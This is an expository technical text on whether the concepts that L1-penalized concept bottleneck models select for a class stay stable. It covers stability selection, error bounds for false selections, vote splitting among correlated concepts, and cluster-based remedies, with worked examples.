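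These figures describe the concepts active for an image rather than the weights selected for a class. The final layer is the same for the clean and the corrupted image, so the selected weights cannot change. Only the concept scores change, and with them the contributions that a reader sees. Label-Free CBM has continuous scores, so the test also needed a cut-off for counting a concept as active. Uyterlinde and colleagues chose one that gave both models the same average number of active concepts. This makes the comparison fairer, but the value of 0.3 depends partly on that choice.

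*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to alter either an image's general appearance or individual concepts. On bird images, predictions changed more often in the concept model than in an ordinary classifier, but after correction for multiple tests the difference was significant only when five concepts were altered. On a simpler dataset, both models were almost perfectly stable. The number of altered concepts did not fully explain the changed predictions. The size of the change in the model's concept scores explained them better, which makes sense if the classifier gives many concepts little weight.

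### The missing measurement

A direct test of stability would refit the sparse final layer on resampled images, or after retraining the concept layer, and report how closely the sets of concepts selected for each class agree. No published concept-model study found so far does this. Uyterlinde and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, the field has no standard measure of explanation stability. They report that the accuracy of Label-Free CBM, with all the training data and 20 concepts per class, has a standard deviation of 0.13 percentage points over three seeds. The calculations above show why this small deviation is not evidence that the selected concepts are stable.

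*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) resamples the images used to name a neuron, counts how often each concept is chosen as the name, and reports a set of likely names instead of one. The same approach could apply to the concept weights of a class in an L1-penalized classifier.

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of a seed on selection. Its model predicts hospital deaths from patient records through learned concepts. One experiment kept the concepts fixed and retrained only the component that selects among them, using five seeds. The resulting importance rankings had a correlation of 0.87. This is high, but it concerns the concepts used for each patient, and the selection does not use an L1 penalty. Concepts near the cut-off can also move in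 and out of the selected set even when the overall ranking is fairly stable.

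## Stability selection: refitting on half-samples and counting

A builder usually has only one training set, but can see how the selected concepts might change with new images by treating parts of that set as new samples. Stability selection refits the classifier on many random halves of the images and counts how often each concept gets a nonzero weight. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed this method in *Stability Selection* (2008) for any procedure that selects variables, and used the lasso as their main example. They also proved a limit on the expected number of false selections, which a single lasso fit does not provide.

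### The procedure for one class

For the class "zebra", the steps are:

1. Draw half of the training images at random, without replacement.
2. Fit the final layer on that half and record the selected set for "zebra".
3. Repeat this about 100 times, each time with a new random half.
4. For each concept, compute the selection frequency, which is the share of refits that selected it.
5. Keep the concepts whose selection frequency is at least π.

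Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest a π between 0.6 and 0.9 and find that results vary little within that range. They use half-samples because these behave most like bootstrap samples (as many images as the dataset has, drawn with replacement) and are faster to fit. Each fit of a softmax layer produces weights for every class, so the same 100 refits serve all classes.

In the two-concept example with ρ = 0.95 and λ₁ = 0.1, each half-sample of a 200-image dataset contains 100 images. By the earlier approximation, a lasso fitted to 100 new images has a 94% chance of selecting concept 1 and a 38% chance of selecting concept 2. With a threshold of π = 0.9, stability selection would usually keep concept 1 and drop concept 2.

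The frequencies from one dataset can be far from these probabilities, because all the half-samples come from the same 200 images. Concept 2's selection frequency is about 7% if the measured gap between c₁ and c₂ is one standard deviation above its true value of 0.03, and about 71% if the gap is one standard deviation below. More refits reduce only the error from drawing a limited number of halves, which is about 3 percentage points for a frequency of 90% and 100 refits.

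### The stability path and the maximum over λ

Repeating the count at many values of λ gives each concept a stability path, the curve of its selection frequency against λ. Meinshausen and Bühlmann compared stability paths with the lasso's regularization path on measurements of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that only those six could still predict vitamin production. Three of the six stood out from the shuffled genes on the regularization path, and at least four did on the stability path. The lasso model chosen by cross-validation included 14 shuffled genes.

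In the original procedure, a concept passes if its frequency reaches π at any λ in a chosen range. This matters for concepts that enter the path and later leave it, as concept 2 did in the elastic-net example. But the limit on false selections then depends on how many concepts a refit selects anywhere in the range, so a wide range weakens the limit. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (Philipp, Lee and Xing, 2017) used a single setting instead, partly because taking the maximum frequency over the range gave worse results on average in its experiments. A single λ is also simpler to explain.

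### Random penalties

Subsampling alone does not correct the lasso's lasting error in Zhao and Yu's example. The lasso selects the summary "a water bird" in nearly every large sample, so its selection frequency is high too. To address this, Meinshausen and Bühlmann propose the randomized lasso, which randomly gives each concept either the normal penalty or a larger one in each refit. The larger penalty is λ₁ divided by a number below 1 that they call the weakness.

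In that example, with λ₁ = 0.1 and a weakness of 0.4, each concept has a penalty of 0.1 or 0.25, here with equal probability. The summary gets zero weight if its penalty is more than two thirds of the combined penalties on "a long bill" and "webbed feet". This happens when the summary's penalty is 0.25 and at most one of the other two penalties is 0.25, since ⅔ × (0.10 + 0.25) = 0.233. The probability of this is 3/8, so with unlimited data the summary has a selection frequency of 62.5%. The other two concepts keep a nonzero weight in every refit, so a threshold of π = 0.9 keeps exactly the two concepts that the label depends on.

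Meinshausen and Bühlmann found the same pattern in a simulation with 200 variables and 200 samples. They recommend combining random penalties with half-samples and choosing a weakness between 0.2 and 0.8. They also prove that the randomized lasso can find the right variables when the irrepresentable condition fails, but their theorem requires that no group of variables up to a certain size be close to linearly dependent. Even with seven relevant variables, the fewest the theorem allows, that size is almost 4,000. The scores of the ImageNet Label-Free CBM have at most 2,048 independent dimensions, so the theorem does not cover that model. The method may still work there, but the support for it comes from simulations.

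### The limit on false selections

Let p be the number of concepts on the list, q the average number that a refit selects for the class, and V the number of irrelevant concepts that stability selection keeps. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that

$$E(V)\;\le\;\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}$$

The proof uses pairs of halves that have no images in common. Under the assumptions below, a refit selects any given irrelevant concept with probability at most q/p. The two halves of a pair are independent samples, so the refits on both halves select it with probability at most (q/p)².

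Suppose the concept has a selection frequency of at least 0.9. The classifier then omits it on at most 10% of the halves, so at most 20% of the pairs contain a half where it is omitted, and the classifier selects it on both halves in at least 80% of the pairs. For a selection frequency of at least π, this share is at least 2π − 1. By Markov's inequality, a share whose mean is at most (q/p)² reaches 2π − 1 with probability at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1). Summing over the irrelevant concepts, of which there are at most p, gives the bound.

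The theorem assumes that the images are independent draws and that the selector favours relevant concepts at least as much as a random choice would. Both assumptions are mild for a typical image dataset. The theorem also assumes that the irrelevant concepts are exchangeable, which implies that a refit is equally likely to select any of them by mistake. Philipp and colleagues point out that a small change to the correlations between variables is enough to violate this assumption. It is clearly false for a concept list, since a refit for a species of duck is far more likely to select "a water bird" by mistake than "a keyboard".

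Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the bound on two real genetic datasets, using artificial labels so that they knew which variables were relevant. Stability selection found nearly as many relevant variables as a lasso tuned by cross-validation, with far fewer false ones. The number of false selections stayed close to the stated limit of 2.5, although the formula gives 4 for the settings they describe (q² = 0.8p and π = 0.6). This is encouraging, but because the test used genes rather than concept phrases, it is weak evidence about lists with many near-synonyms.

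### Complementary pairs and a different definition of error

*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) removes the assumptions about exchangeability and guessing. Its method splits the images at random into two halves, called a complementary pair, and refits on each half. Repeating this for 50 splits again gives 100 refits.

They also redefine an error as keeping a concept that the lasso would select with probability at most θ on a new sample half the size of the dataset, whether or not the concept is relevant. The expected number of errors is then at most θ/(2π − 1) times the expected number of these low-probability concepts that a single refit selects. Setting θ to q/p, the average selection probability across the list, gives a bound of q²/((2π − 1)p), the same formula as before. The result holds for any selector and any number of pairs, even one. *Cluster Stability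 Selection* notes that these guarantees are stronger than the original ones when there is a single λ.

Defining errors without reference to "true" variables suits concept models, which have no true weights, but it gives a weaker guarantee. With p = 200 and q = 30, θ is 0.15, so the bound covers only concepts that have at most a 15% chance of being selected on a new half-size sample. A concept with a selection probability of 50% that reaches a frequency of 0.9 by luck does not count as an error. Setting θ to 0.5 would include such concepts but would raise the bound to almost 19 errors per class. Keeping "a water bird" is never an error by this definition, because the plain lasso selects it in nearly every sample.

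### The numbers for a concept model

At π = 0.9, a model with 200 concepts and 30 selected per refit has a limit of 900/(0.8 × 200) = 5.6 false concepts per class. The selection frequencies for a class add up to q = 30, so at most 33 concepts can reach 0.9, and 5.6 is a substantial share of them. A limit of one requires q to be at most 12, well below the 25 to 35 concepts per class of a Label-Free CBM. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) advises choosing q large enough to include all the relevant variables, which conflicts with q = 12 if a class needs 30 concepts.

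A longer list of concepts lowers the limit because each irrelevant concept is less likely to be selected repeatedly. With 4,500 concepts and q = 30, the limit is 0.25 false concepts per class, or 250 over the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. To expect no more than one false concept in the whole model, the builder would have to allow only one concept per class in each refit.

Shah and Samworth tighten these limits by making assumptions about the share of pairs in which both halves select a given concept. Markov's inequality is exact only if this share is always either 0 or 2π − 1, while in their simulations its distribution tailed off smoothly. Assuming a single peak already helps. A stricter assumption, r-concavity, also restricts how slowly the tail can fall. These are the limits per class at π = 0.9 with 50 pairs:

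| Concepts on the list | Selected per refit | No shape assumption | Single peak | r-concave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 30 | 5.6 | 1.9 | not tabulated |
| 4,500 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.09 | below 0.03 |

With the r-concave limit, the ImageNet total falls from 250 to at most 27. A builder could also use the tighter limit to lower the threshold. For 200 concepts and q = 12, π = 0.59 is enough to keep the limit below one. The evidence for the shape assumptions comes from simulations, although these included logistic regression and correlated variables. In Shah and Samworth's reported results, the errors exceeded the r-concave limit only once, at 1.034 against a limit of 1.

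In their example with real data, an overly cautious bound made classification less accurate. They used L1-penalized logistic regression to distinguish 40 colon tumours from 22 normal samples by the activity of 1,908 genes. With q = 8 and a limit of 0.5 errors, the original bound led to 1.1 selected genes on average and a classification error of about 22%, compared with 5.1 genes and about 16% for the r-concave bound.

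When Shah and Samworth gave both methods ideal settings, stability selection and the plain lasso found similar numbers of relevant variables. The main advantage of stability selection is therefore its known error limit, since nobody knows the ideal λ in practice. Their procedure lost some power at correlations of 0.75 and above, which are common among concept scores.

### What to resample

The fastest option is to compute the concept scores once and refit only the final layer. If fitting time is proportional to the number of images, 100 half-sample refits take as long as 50 full ones. GLM-SAGA takes 33 minutes to fit its path on 50,000 photographs, so the 100 refits would take a little over a day.

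The resulting frequencies leave out variation from the concept layer, which can determine whether a concept is selected. In the earlier example, retraining lowered c₁ from 0.50 to 0.49 and ρ from 0.95 to 0.93. With 20,000 images, and so 10,000 in each half, concept 2 has an expected selection frequency of less than 0.1% under the old scores and about 97% under the new ones. A builder who tested either set of scores alone would find the selection almost perfectly stable.

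Retraining the concept layer on each half-sample captures this variation but requires training the layer 100 times. A compromise is to retrain it on five complementary pairs of half-samples and require a concept to appear in at least nine of the ten selected sets. Frequencies from ten refits are coarse, but Shah and Samworth's basic bound still applies because it holds for any number of pairs.

Fixed scores also raise a problem with the bound. *2D Stability Selection* (2026), which extends the complementary-pairs theorem, states that the selector may use only its own half-sample and that any tuning must be fixed in advance or computed from that half alone. A concept layer trained on all the images breaks this rule because the scores in one half then depend on images in the other.

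Training the concept layer on separate images removes the dependence it would otherwise create between the halves, although the bound then applies only to that concept layer. In a Label-Free CBM, the layer learns from the training images but not their class labels, so the dependence may be weak. The builder should still standardize the scores within each half. Near-identical photographs, such as frames from one video, belong in the same half, because splitting them would make the halves dependent.

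### Rare classes

A random half of the dataset may contain few or no images of a rare class. If a class has four training images, about one half-sample in sixteen contains none of them, and a refit on that half-sample cannot select anything meaningful for the class. Shah and Samworth therefore draw stratified subsamples, which have the same class proportions as the full data. Their theory still applies if we interpret the bound as an average over datasets with those proportions.

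Even with stratification, a class with 30 training images gives each refit only 15 positive examples for choosing among hundreds of concepts. A low selection frequency may then mean only that 15 images are too few. Selection frequencies describe classifiers trained on half the data, and a weak but useful concept can be much easier to detect in the full dataset. *RobustModelMaker* (2026), a software framework that uses stability selection with a default threshold of 0.7, also cautions that a feature that fails the threshold may still be informative. It may also have failed because correlated proxies split the selections.

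### Holding λ or q fixed

If λ stays the same in every refit, the number of selected concepts varies, and the builder can estimate q for each class by adding up the selection frequencies of its concepts. *View selection in multi-view stacking* (2020) instead fixes q and lowers λ in each half-sample until the model has selected q variables.

Fixing λ at the value chosen for the full dataset can greatly increase q. Suppose 200 irrelevant concepts are uncorrelated with everything else, and take λ₁ = 0.1 and σ² = 1 as before. With 1,000 images, about 0.3 enter by chance on average, but with half-samples of 500, about 5 do, because the measured correlations are noisier. Choosing λ on the full dataset also breaks the rule that tuning must not use the other half. Fixing q instead avoids both problems.

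In a concept model, however, all classes usually share one λ, so the builder can fix only the average number of concepts per class. The limit grows with q², so classes with long explanations account for a disproportionate share of the expected errors. With 200 concepts and π = 0.9, the limit is 2.5 for a class with q = 20 and 10 for a class with q = 40. Reporting q and the limit for each class is therefore better than reporting one figure for the whole model.

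The exact value of q may matter less than it appears from these numbers. Shah and Samworth found that different values led to similar final selections, provided they adjusted π to keep the same error limit. In the colon data, the selected genes hardly changed between q = 8 and q = 12.

Other methods choose the settings by stability. *Automated calibration for stability selection in penalised regression and graphical models* (2021) sorts features into stably selected, stably excluded and unstable ones, then picks the λ and π for which this pattern would be least likely if every feature had the same chance of selection. *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (2024) looks for a λ that makes the refits agree well with little loss of accuracy. Both are sensible ways to avoid arbitrary settings, but refits can also agree because the lasso wrongly selects the same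 summary concept every time.

### Bolasso

*Bolasso* (Bach, 2008) proposed a stricter rule. It fits the lasso to 128 bootstrap samples, keeps only the variables that every fit selected, and refits their weights without a penalty. This is close to stability selection with π = 1.

Bach proves that Bolasso finds the right variables even when the irrepresentable condition fails, if the number of variables is fixed and λ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. At that rate, the lasso selects each relevant variable almost always and each irrelevant one only some of the time, so intersecting the selected sets removes the irrelevant ones. In Zhao and Yu's example with λ₁ = σ/√n, the lasso leaves out the summary in about 16% of new samples, however large they are. With a fixed λ₁ of 0.1 and plenty of data, the lasso selects the summary in every sample, so Bolasso keeps it.

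Meinshausen and Bühlmann favour the randomized lasso in this comparison because, if λ is too large, it only misses some relevant variables, while Bolasso can keep irrelevant ones. Requiring unanimity also tends to exclude borderline concepts. If a concept had a 99% chance of selection in each of 128 independent fits, it would pass all of them only 28% of the time. This is only a rough guide because bootstrap samples of one dataset are not independent.

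### Use on learned features and concepts

No published study found so far applies stability selection to the concept scores of a bottleneck model. *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features* (2021) comes closest, using the half-sample procedure, with a lasso over a grid of λ values, to assess features a model has learned from data. The study shows that the procedure can work on learned features, but these features have no names, so it does not test whether the stated reasons for a class would stay the same.

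The neuron-naming method in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* also counts how often each name appears across resamples, but it adds names to its answer, starting with the most frequent, until their combined count reaches a threshold. If "a street" appears in 55 of 100 resamples and "a road" in the other 45, a threshold of 90 returns both names. With the same counts and π = 0.9, stability selection would return neither.

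## Why correlated concepts fail the test, and how counting by cluster repairs it

Any group of interchangeable concepts can fail stability selection. If the lasso keeps only one of them in each refit, their selection frequencies add up to 100%, so the average is 50% for two concepts and 10% for ten. A much weaker concept with no near-equivalent on the list can appear in every refit and pass. Shah and Samworth described this as correlated variables splitting the vote.

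### A proof for two proxies

People had long said that the lasso tends to select one variable from a correlated group. Faletto and Bien, in *Cluster Stability Selection*, believe they were the first to turn this into a precise statement with a proof. In their set-up, the label depends on a hidden variable Z and an observed feature X₃:

$$y=\beta Z+X_3+\varepsilon$$

Z is unobserved, but the data contain two proxies for it, X₁ and X₂, each equal to Z plus its own noise of the same variance. Z and X₃ are independent with variance 1, and β is slightly above 1, so Z matters a little more than X₃. For example, if Z is a zebra's striped coat, X₁ and X₂ could be the scores for "striped" and "black-and-white pattern", and X₃ could be the score for "hooves".

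Their Theorem 1 shows that, as the sample grows, the probability that X₁ enters the regularization path first and X₃ second approaches 1/2. By symmetry, the same is true of X₂ followed by X₃. Between the second and third entries, the lasso model therefore almost always contains X₃ and exactly one of the proxies.

In the earlier two-concept equations, the second proxy enters only when λ₁ has fallen to c₁ − (c₁ − c₂)/(1 − ρ), which is 0.30 if ρ = 0.99, c₁ = 0.500 and c₂ = 0.498. An unrelated concept with a correlation of 0.45 with the label enters earlier, at λ₁ = 0.45. With 5,000 images and σ² = 1, a gap of 0.002 between c₁ and c₂ is typical for two equally good proxies.

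Corollary 2 applies this to stability selection. On each half-sample, the selector keeps the first two features to enter the path. The expected selection frequencies then approach 1/2 for both X₁ and X₂, and 1 for X₃, so the test ranks X₃ highest.

Yet either proxy alone would predict the label better than X₃. Faletto and Bien prove that a proxy is a better single predictor than an observed feature with weight β_k whenever β²/β_k² exceeds 1 plus the variance of the proxy's noise. When β is 1.2 and β_k is 1, the proxy is better if its correlation with the hidden variable is above 0.83.

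The theorem covers only a narrow case. The proxies' noise must shrink as the sample grows, and β must lie in a small interval just above 1, because with a much larger β the second proxy could enter before X₃. If the label noise has variance 1, the stated conditions require at least 59,000 observations, and the corollary requires twice as many because it uses half-samples. The theorem shows that vote splitting can happen, but it doesn't show that vote splitting is common in datasets of ordinary size.

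The limits of 1/2 are also averages over many datasets, and the frequencies in any one dataset can be far from them. Suppose the lasso always keeps exactly one of two equal proxies. By the normal approximation used earlier, each proxy's selection frequency is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. At a threshold of π = 0.9, neither proxy passes in about 80% of datasets, and one passes in the other 20%. At π = 0.6, one passes in about 80% of datasets. A lower threshold therefore prevents many omissions, but which proxy passes is still arbitrary.

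### Ten proxies in a simulation

Faletto and Bien also simulated a case with 200 observations of 100 features. Ten features are proxies, correlated at 0.9 with the hidden variable and with one another. Ten others have weak effects of their own, with weights from 1 down to 0.32, and the remaining 80 are noise. The hidden variable has a weight of 1.5.

In the example dataset, many of the weak features were selected more often than the proxies. Across 1,000 repetitions, stability selection predicted worse than the plain lasso at most model sizes.

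If the weights are estimated accurately, a model in this set-up with all ten weak features but no proxy has an expected squared error of 2.25 against the noise-free label. Replacing the weakest feature with one proxy reduces the error to 0.53.

Stability selection still scored highest for stability on Nogueira's index at most model sizes, because it consistently left out the proxies. A selected set can therefore be very stable and still lack the best predictors.

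### Counting the cluster as one unit

Cluster stability selection changes only how selections are counted. The builder divides the concepts into clusters, then refits the classifier on half-samples with all the individual concepts, as before. A cluster counts as selected in a refit if at least one of its members has a nonzero weight. The cluster passes if its selection frequency is at least π.

This table uses invented numbers for the class "zebra":

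| Concept or cluster | Selected in how many of 100 refits | Passes at π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Striped | 51 | No |
| Black-and-white pattern | 49 | No |
| Striped or black-and-white pattern | 98 | Yes |
| Hooves | 70 | No |
| A grassland | 62 | No |

The two pattern concepts appear together in only two refits, so they mostly replace each other. The builder cannot calculate the cluster's frequency of 98 from the two separate frequencies. With frequencies of 51 and 49, the cluster's frequency could be anywhere from 51, if the less frequent concept appears only alongside the other, to 100, if the two never appear together. The builder therefore has to save the selected set from every refit.

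In the set-up of Theorem 1, Faletto and Bien prove that, in large enough samples, the cluster of two proxies has an expected frequency at least as high as that of X₃, which corrects the ranking.

After selection, they combine the members of each cluster into one score and give it a single weight in the final model. They propose three ways to do this:

- Simple averaging gives all members equal weight.
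- Weighted averaging weights each member in proportion to its own selection frequency.
- The sparse version uses only the most frequently selected member, or averages the leading members if they are tied.

For prediction, the best weights are inversely proportional to the variance of each proxy's noise. A proxy with a noise variance of 0.1 should get three times the weight of one with 0.3. Simple averaging is best if all members are equally noisy. If they aren't, weighted averaging may come closer to the best weights, provided the lasso selects the less noisy proxies more often. In the zebra example, the sparse version would give "striped" as the reason based on 51 selections against 49.

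### The error limit for clusters

The complementary-pairs guarantee also holds for clusters, because the same proof works for them. If there are K clusters and a refit selects q of them on average, the limit is q²/((2π − 1)K). It applies to clusters whose selection probability on a new half-size sample is at most q/K.

Clustering can loosen this limit. Suppose 200 concepts form 100 pairs of near-synonyms, and a refit selects 30 concepts from 28 pairs. At π = 0.9, the limit rises from 5.6 false concepts per class to 9.8 false clusters. Grouping halves the number of units, but q only falls from 30 to 28 because the lasso seldom selects both members of a pair.

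The guarantee holds for any division into clusters, even a meaningless one, so a cluster can pass simply because it is large. If a refit selects each of 15 unrelated concepts independently with 15% probability, it selects at least one of them 91% of the time. Passing this cluster is not an error under the guarantee, because its selection probability is high. A builder can check for this by comparing each cluster's frequency with the frequencies of random groups of the same size.

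### Results in simulations and on plant genes

In the ten-proxy simulation, Faletto and Bien gave their method the correct clusters. The sparse version of the method predicted better than the lasso and ordinary stability selection. It also predicted slightly better than the protolasso, which keeps only the member of each cluster most correlated with the label and then runs the lasso.

Simple averaging did better still in both prediction and stability, but the comparison favours it. The average of the ten proxies counts as only one feature when model sizes are compared, yet its correlation with the hidden variable is 0.94, against 0.90 for a single proxy. Faletto and Bien acknowledge this advantage. Averaging also selects all the members of a cluster at once, so the choice among them cannot vary.

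In another simulation, five proxies had a correlation of 0.9 with the hidden variable and ten had a correlation of 0.5. Weighted averaging now gave the best predictions, which suggests that selection frequencies reflect how noisy the proxies are. Weighted averaging was about as stable as simple averaging.

The test on real data used 1,058 samples of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small flowering plant. The task was to predict flowering time from 1,000 genetic variants, many of them correlated with their neighbours on the genome. Faletto and Bien split the samples at random 100 times, each time using 423 for selection, 423 for fitting the weights and 212 for testing. In this test they estimated the clusters, by grouping variants with an absolute correlation of at least 0.5.

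Weighted averaging produced the model with the lowest test error. Cluster stability selection with either kind of averaging was the most stable method at most model sizes, including those from 20 to 35, where predictions were best. These results are evidence that the method works with estimated clusters, but all 100 splits reuse the same plants, so they understate how much the results would vary with new plants.

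### Clusters from scores or from names

The builder of a concept model could cluster concepts by the correlations between their scores or by the similarity of their names. Score correlations indicate vote splitting better, because name similarity would miss pairs such as "grey wings" and "grey tail".

Clustering concepts by name can also group ones that should stay apart. "A long bill" and "a short bill" differ by one word, and a text encoder may give them similar vectors. If "a long bill" has a positive weight in half of the refits and "a short bill" has a positive weight in the other half, the cluster has a frequency of 100%, even though the two halves link the class to opposite bill lengths.

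Clustering by absolute correlation can group concepts whose scores move in opposite directions, so one score must be negated before averaging. Otherwise, two standardized scores with a correlation of −0.95 nearly cancel, and their average has a variance of only 0.025. The relevant correlations can also differ between classes, so two concepts may be interchangeable for "zebra" but not for "tiger".

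Clusters based on concept names stay the same when the images or the concept layer changes. Clusters based on scores may change, so the builder should fix them before the refits, ideally using separate images. A reasonable compromise is to form the clusters from scores and describe them with names. If a cluster's members share a meaning, one phrase can stand for the cluster. Otherwise, the explanation should list the members, as in "grey wings or grey tail".

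Which concepts pass also depends on the correlation cut-off. In the invented zebra example, suppose the two pattern concepts have a correlation of 0.95, "hooves" and "a grassland" have 0.60, and all other pairs are below 0.5. At a cut-off of 0.97, no concepts are grouped and nothing passes. At 0.9, the two pattern concepts form a cluster, which passes. At 0.5, the value from the plant study, "hooves" and "a grassland" also form a cluster. If 94 of the 100 refits select at least one of them, this cluster passes too, although it combines a part of the animal with the background of the photograph.

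The same 100 refits therefore support zero, one or two reasons, depending on the cut-off. Publishing the results for several cut-offs would show readers how much this number changes.

### Clustering before the lasso

*Correlated variables in regression* (Bühlmann, Rütimann and colleagues, 2012) proposes the cluster representative lasso, which groups correlated variables into clusters, averages the members of each cluster, and then fits a lasso to the averages. If an average has a nonzero weight, every member of its cluster counts as selected. "Striped" and "black-and-white pattern" would then share one weight, so neither could displace the other.

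Averaging works well if the members have similar effects. For independent clusters with equal correlations ρ inside each one, Bühlmann and colleagues show that the cluster's weight is the sum of its members' true weights. Using the average adds a squared error of

$$(1-\rho)\sum_{j}(\beta_j-\bar\beta)^2$$

for each cluster, where β̄ is the average true weight of its members. For two concepts with weights of 1 and 0 and a correlation of 0.95, the added error is only 0.025. If the weights are 2 and −2, they sum to zero, the cluster disappears from the model, and the added error is 0.4. Bühlmann and colleagues built an example with this kind of cancellation, and the plain lasso predicted better. The method therefore suits synonyms better than correlated concepts that count in opposite directions.

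In simulations with 100 observations, 1,000 variables and 20 relevant ones, the cluster representative lasso predicted about as well as the plain lasso. Its errors were 10.8 against 11.9 in one setting and 27.9 against 27.2 in another. In most settings it included more of the relevant variables for the same number selected. The simulations also included a group lasso, which keeps a separate weight for each member but selects or drops whole clusters. The group lasso avoids the cancellation problem, but in one setting its error was 248 against 17 for the plain lasso.

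Cutting the cluster hierarchy at a poor level can greatly increase prediction error. With gene measurements from 71 bacterial samples and simulated labels, Bühlmann and colleagues used a common rule that cuts the hierarchy at its largest jump. The rule created one huge cluster, and the prediction error of the cluster representative lasso was 39.02, compared with 2.47 for the plain lasso. With a second clustering method, designed to leave little linear dependence between clusters, the error was also 2.47.

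They suggest using the largest clusters that still predict reasonably well in cross-validation. This would have ruled out the huge cluster, but not necessarily a merger of "hooves" and "a grassland", which might reduce accuracy only slightly.

Finding good clusters among thousands of concepts is difficult. Gauraha and Parui (2016), in *Efficient Clustering of Correlated Variables and Variable Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Models*, start with a lasso to shorten the list. They then add back the variables that correlate strongly with the selected ones, cluster this smaller set, and select again by cluster. Adding back the correlated variables is useful for a concept model even without the other steps, because it shows the dropped proxies alongside the selected concept.

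### A penalty against correlated pairs

The methods so far keep correlated concepts together. Takada, Suzuki and Fujisawa (2017), in *Independently Interpretable Lasso*, do the opposite and discourage the model from using both members of a correlated pair. They argue that a weight is easier to interpret if the other selected variables do not carry the same information. Their penalty is

$$\lambda_1\Big[\sum_j|w_j|+\frac{a}{2}\sum_{j\neq k}R_{jk}|w_j||w_k|\Big],\qquad R_{jk}=\frac{|\rho_{jk}|}{1-|\rho_{jk}|}$$

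The number a sets the strength of the extra term, which is zero for any pair in which either weight is zero. R is 1 for a correlation of 0.5 and 19 for a correlation of 0.95, so using two near-synonyms together is heavily penalized.

This penalty can also correct the lasso's tendency to select a summary concept. Take two uncorrelated features and their summary X₃ = (X₁ + X₂)/√2. Weights of 2 on X₁ and 1 on X₂ give the same predictions as weights of 1 on X₁ and 1.41 on X₃. The lasso selects the second model because its absolute weights sum to 2.41 instead of 3. The new penalty adds 3.41a to the second model and nothing to the first, so the first has the lower total penalty once a exceeds about 0.17.

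Takada and colleagues tested the method on 50 observations of 100 variables in ten groups, with a correlation of 0.95 within each group and one relevant variable per group. Its prediction error was 1.45, compared with 2.67 for the lasso, and it used 13.5 variables on average instead of 34.1. This set-up suits the method because the relevant variables were uncorrelated with one another. On ten gene-expression datasets, the method had or tied for the lowest classification error on nine, and it used fewer variables than the lasso on all ten.

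These experiments measured accuracy and model size, not agreement between samples. The running example (ρ = 0.95, c₁ = 0.50, c₂ = 0.47) illustrates the likely effect on agreement. With 100 images and a strong extra penalty, the best solution always contains only the concept that looks better in the sample, which is concept 2 about 17% of the time. Two independent samples give identical selected sets 72% of the time, compared with 49% for the lasso. However, the average Jaccard index hardly changes (0.72, compared with 0.71 for the lasso), because sets that differ now share no concepts.

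This choice of R also makes the objective nonconvex. A solution with only concept 1 and another with only concept 2 can both be local minima, so the selected concept may depend on where the solver starts. Retraining on the same data with a different solver seed could then change the reasons for a class.

### The Stable Lasso

In *A Stable Lasso*, Nouraie, Zhu and Muller use Air-HOLP, a method based on ridge regression, to rank the variables with an adjustment for correlation. The variable with rank r has a penalty of λ₁(1 − 1/r), so the top-ranked variable has no penalty, the second has half of λ₁, and the tenth has 90% of it.

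In the two-concept example at λ₁ = 0.1, suppose concept 1 has rank 1 and concept 2 has rank 2. With the original correlations, only concept 1 is in the model. If c₁ and c₂ swap values in a half-sample but the ranks stay fixed, concept 1 keeps a weight of 0.44 and concept 2 gets only 0.04. The lasso would drop concept 1 and give concept 2 a weight of 0.40.

The main simulation in *A Stable Lasso* used 100 observations of 1,000 variables in five groups, with one relevant variable per group and correlations of 0.8 to 0.99 within groups. Over 100 datasets, the median of Nogueira's index across half-samples was 0.75 for the Stable Lasso, while the lasso had the lowest median of the methods compared. The Stable Lasso also identified the relevant variables more accurately than the lasso at every threshold. In a comparison on 25 datasets, it was much more stable than the Independently Interpretable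 Lasso and about as accurate.

The difference was even larger on data from 60 mice with measurements of 22,575 genes. The lasso's highest stability at any λ was 0.054, compared with 0.85 for the Stable Lasso. The Stable Lasso selected two genes, with frequencies of 100% and 88%. Earlier studies with other methods had each reported one of them.

These stability figures partly reflect the study's design. Nouraie and colleagues compute the ranking once, from the full dataset, and reuse it in every half-sample, so the half-samples do not show how much the ranking would change with new data. The top-ranked variable has no penalty, so it gets a nonzero weight in practically every refit even if it is irrelevant, and a selection frequency of 100% is not evidence that it matters.

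The paper warns that fixed, unequal penalties can also stabilize the selection of irrelevant variables. In its simulations, for example, an adaptive lasso that took its penalties from an initial lasso fit was the most stable method in the main comparison but very inaccurate. The complementary-pairs error limit also does not apply, because the ranking uses the full dataset. A fairer test for a concept model would recompute the ranking in each half-sample. The measured stability would probably be lower, but it would reflect the uncertainty in the ranking.

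### A steady group or a steady name

If two concepts are equally good proxies, the data can't determine which one to name. Any method that treats all concepts alike will favour each of them in half of new datasets. Cluster stability selection with simple averaging and the cluster representative lasso avoid this problem by reporting the group. Weighted averaging does too, unless a member's selection frequency is zero. If the clusters are fixed, these methods can select the same group across datasets, but they can't consistently pick one concept within it.

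The sparse version of cluster stability selection and the Independently Interpretable Lasso usually select one concept from a cluster, and that concept can change with a new set of images. The Stable Lasso tends to select the same concept across half-samples of one dataset, but a new dataset can change the ranking and therefore the selection. If one concept is better than its proxies, more data will make all three methods select it more consistently.

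A builder who needs the same wording every time can set a rule in advance, such as always naming a cluster by its shortest phrase. The zebra explanation would then include "striped" whichever of the two pattern concepts a refit selected. The name would only label the cluster, and would not mean that "striped" predicts zebras better than "black-and-white pattern".

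## What to establish before calling a concept decisive for a class

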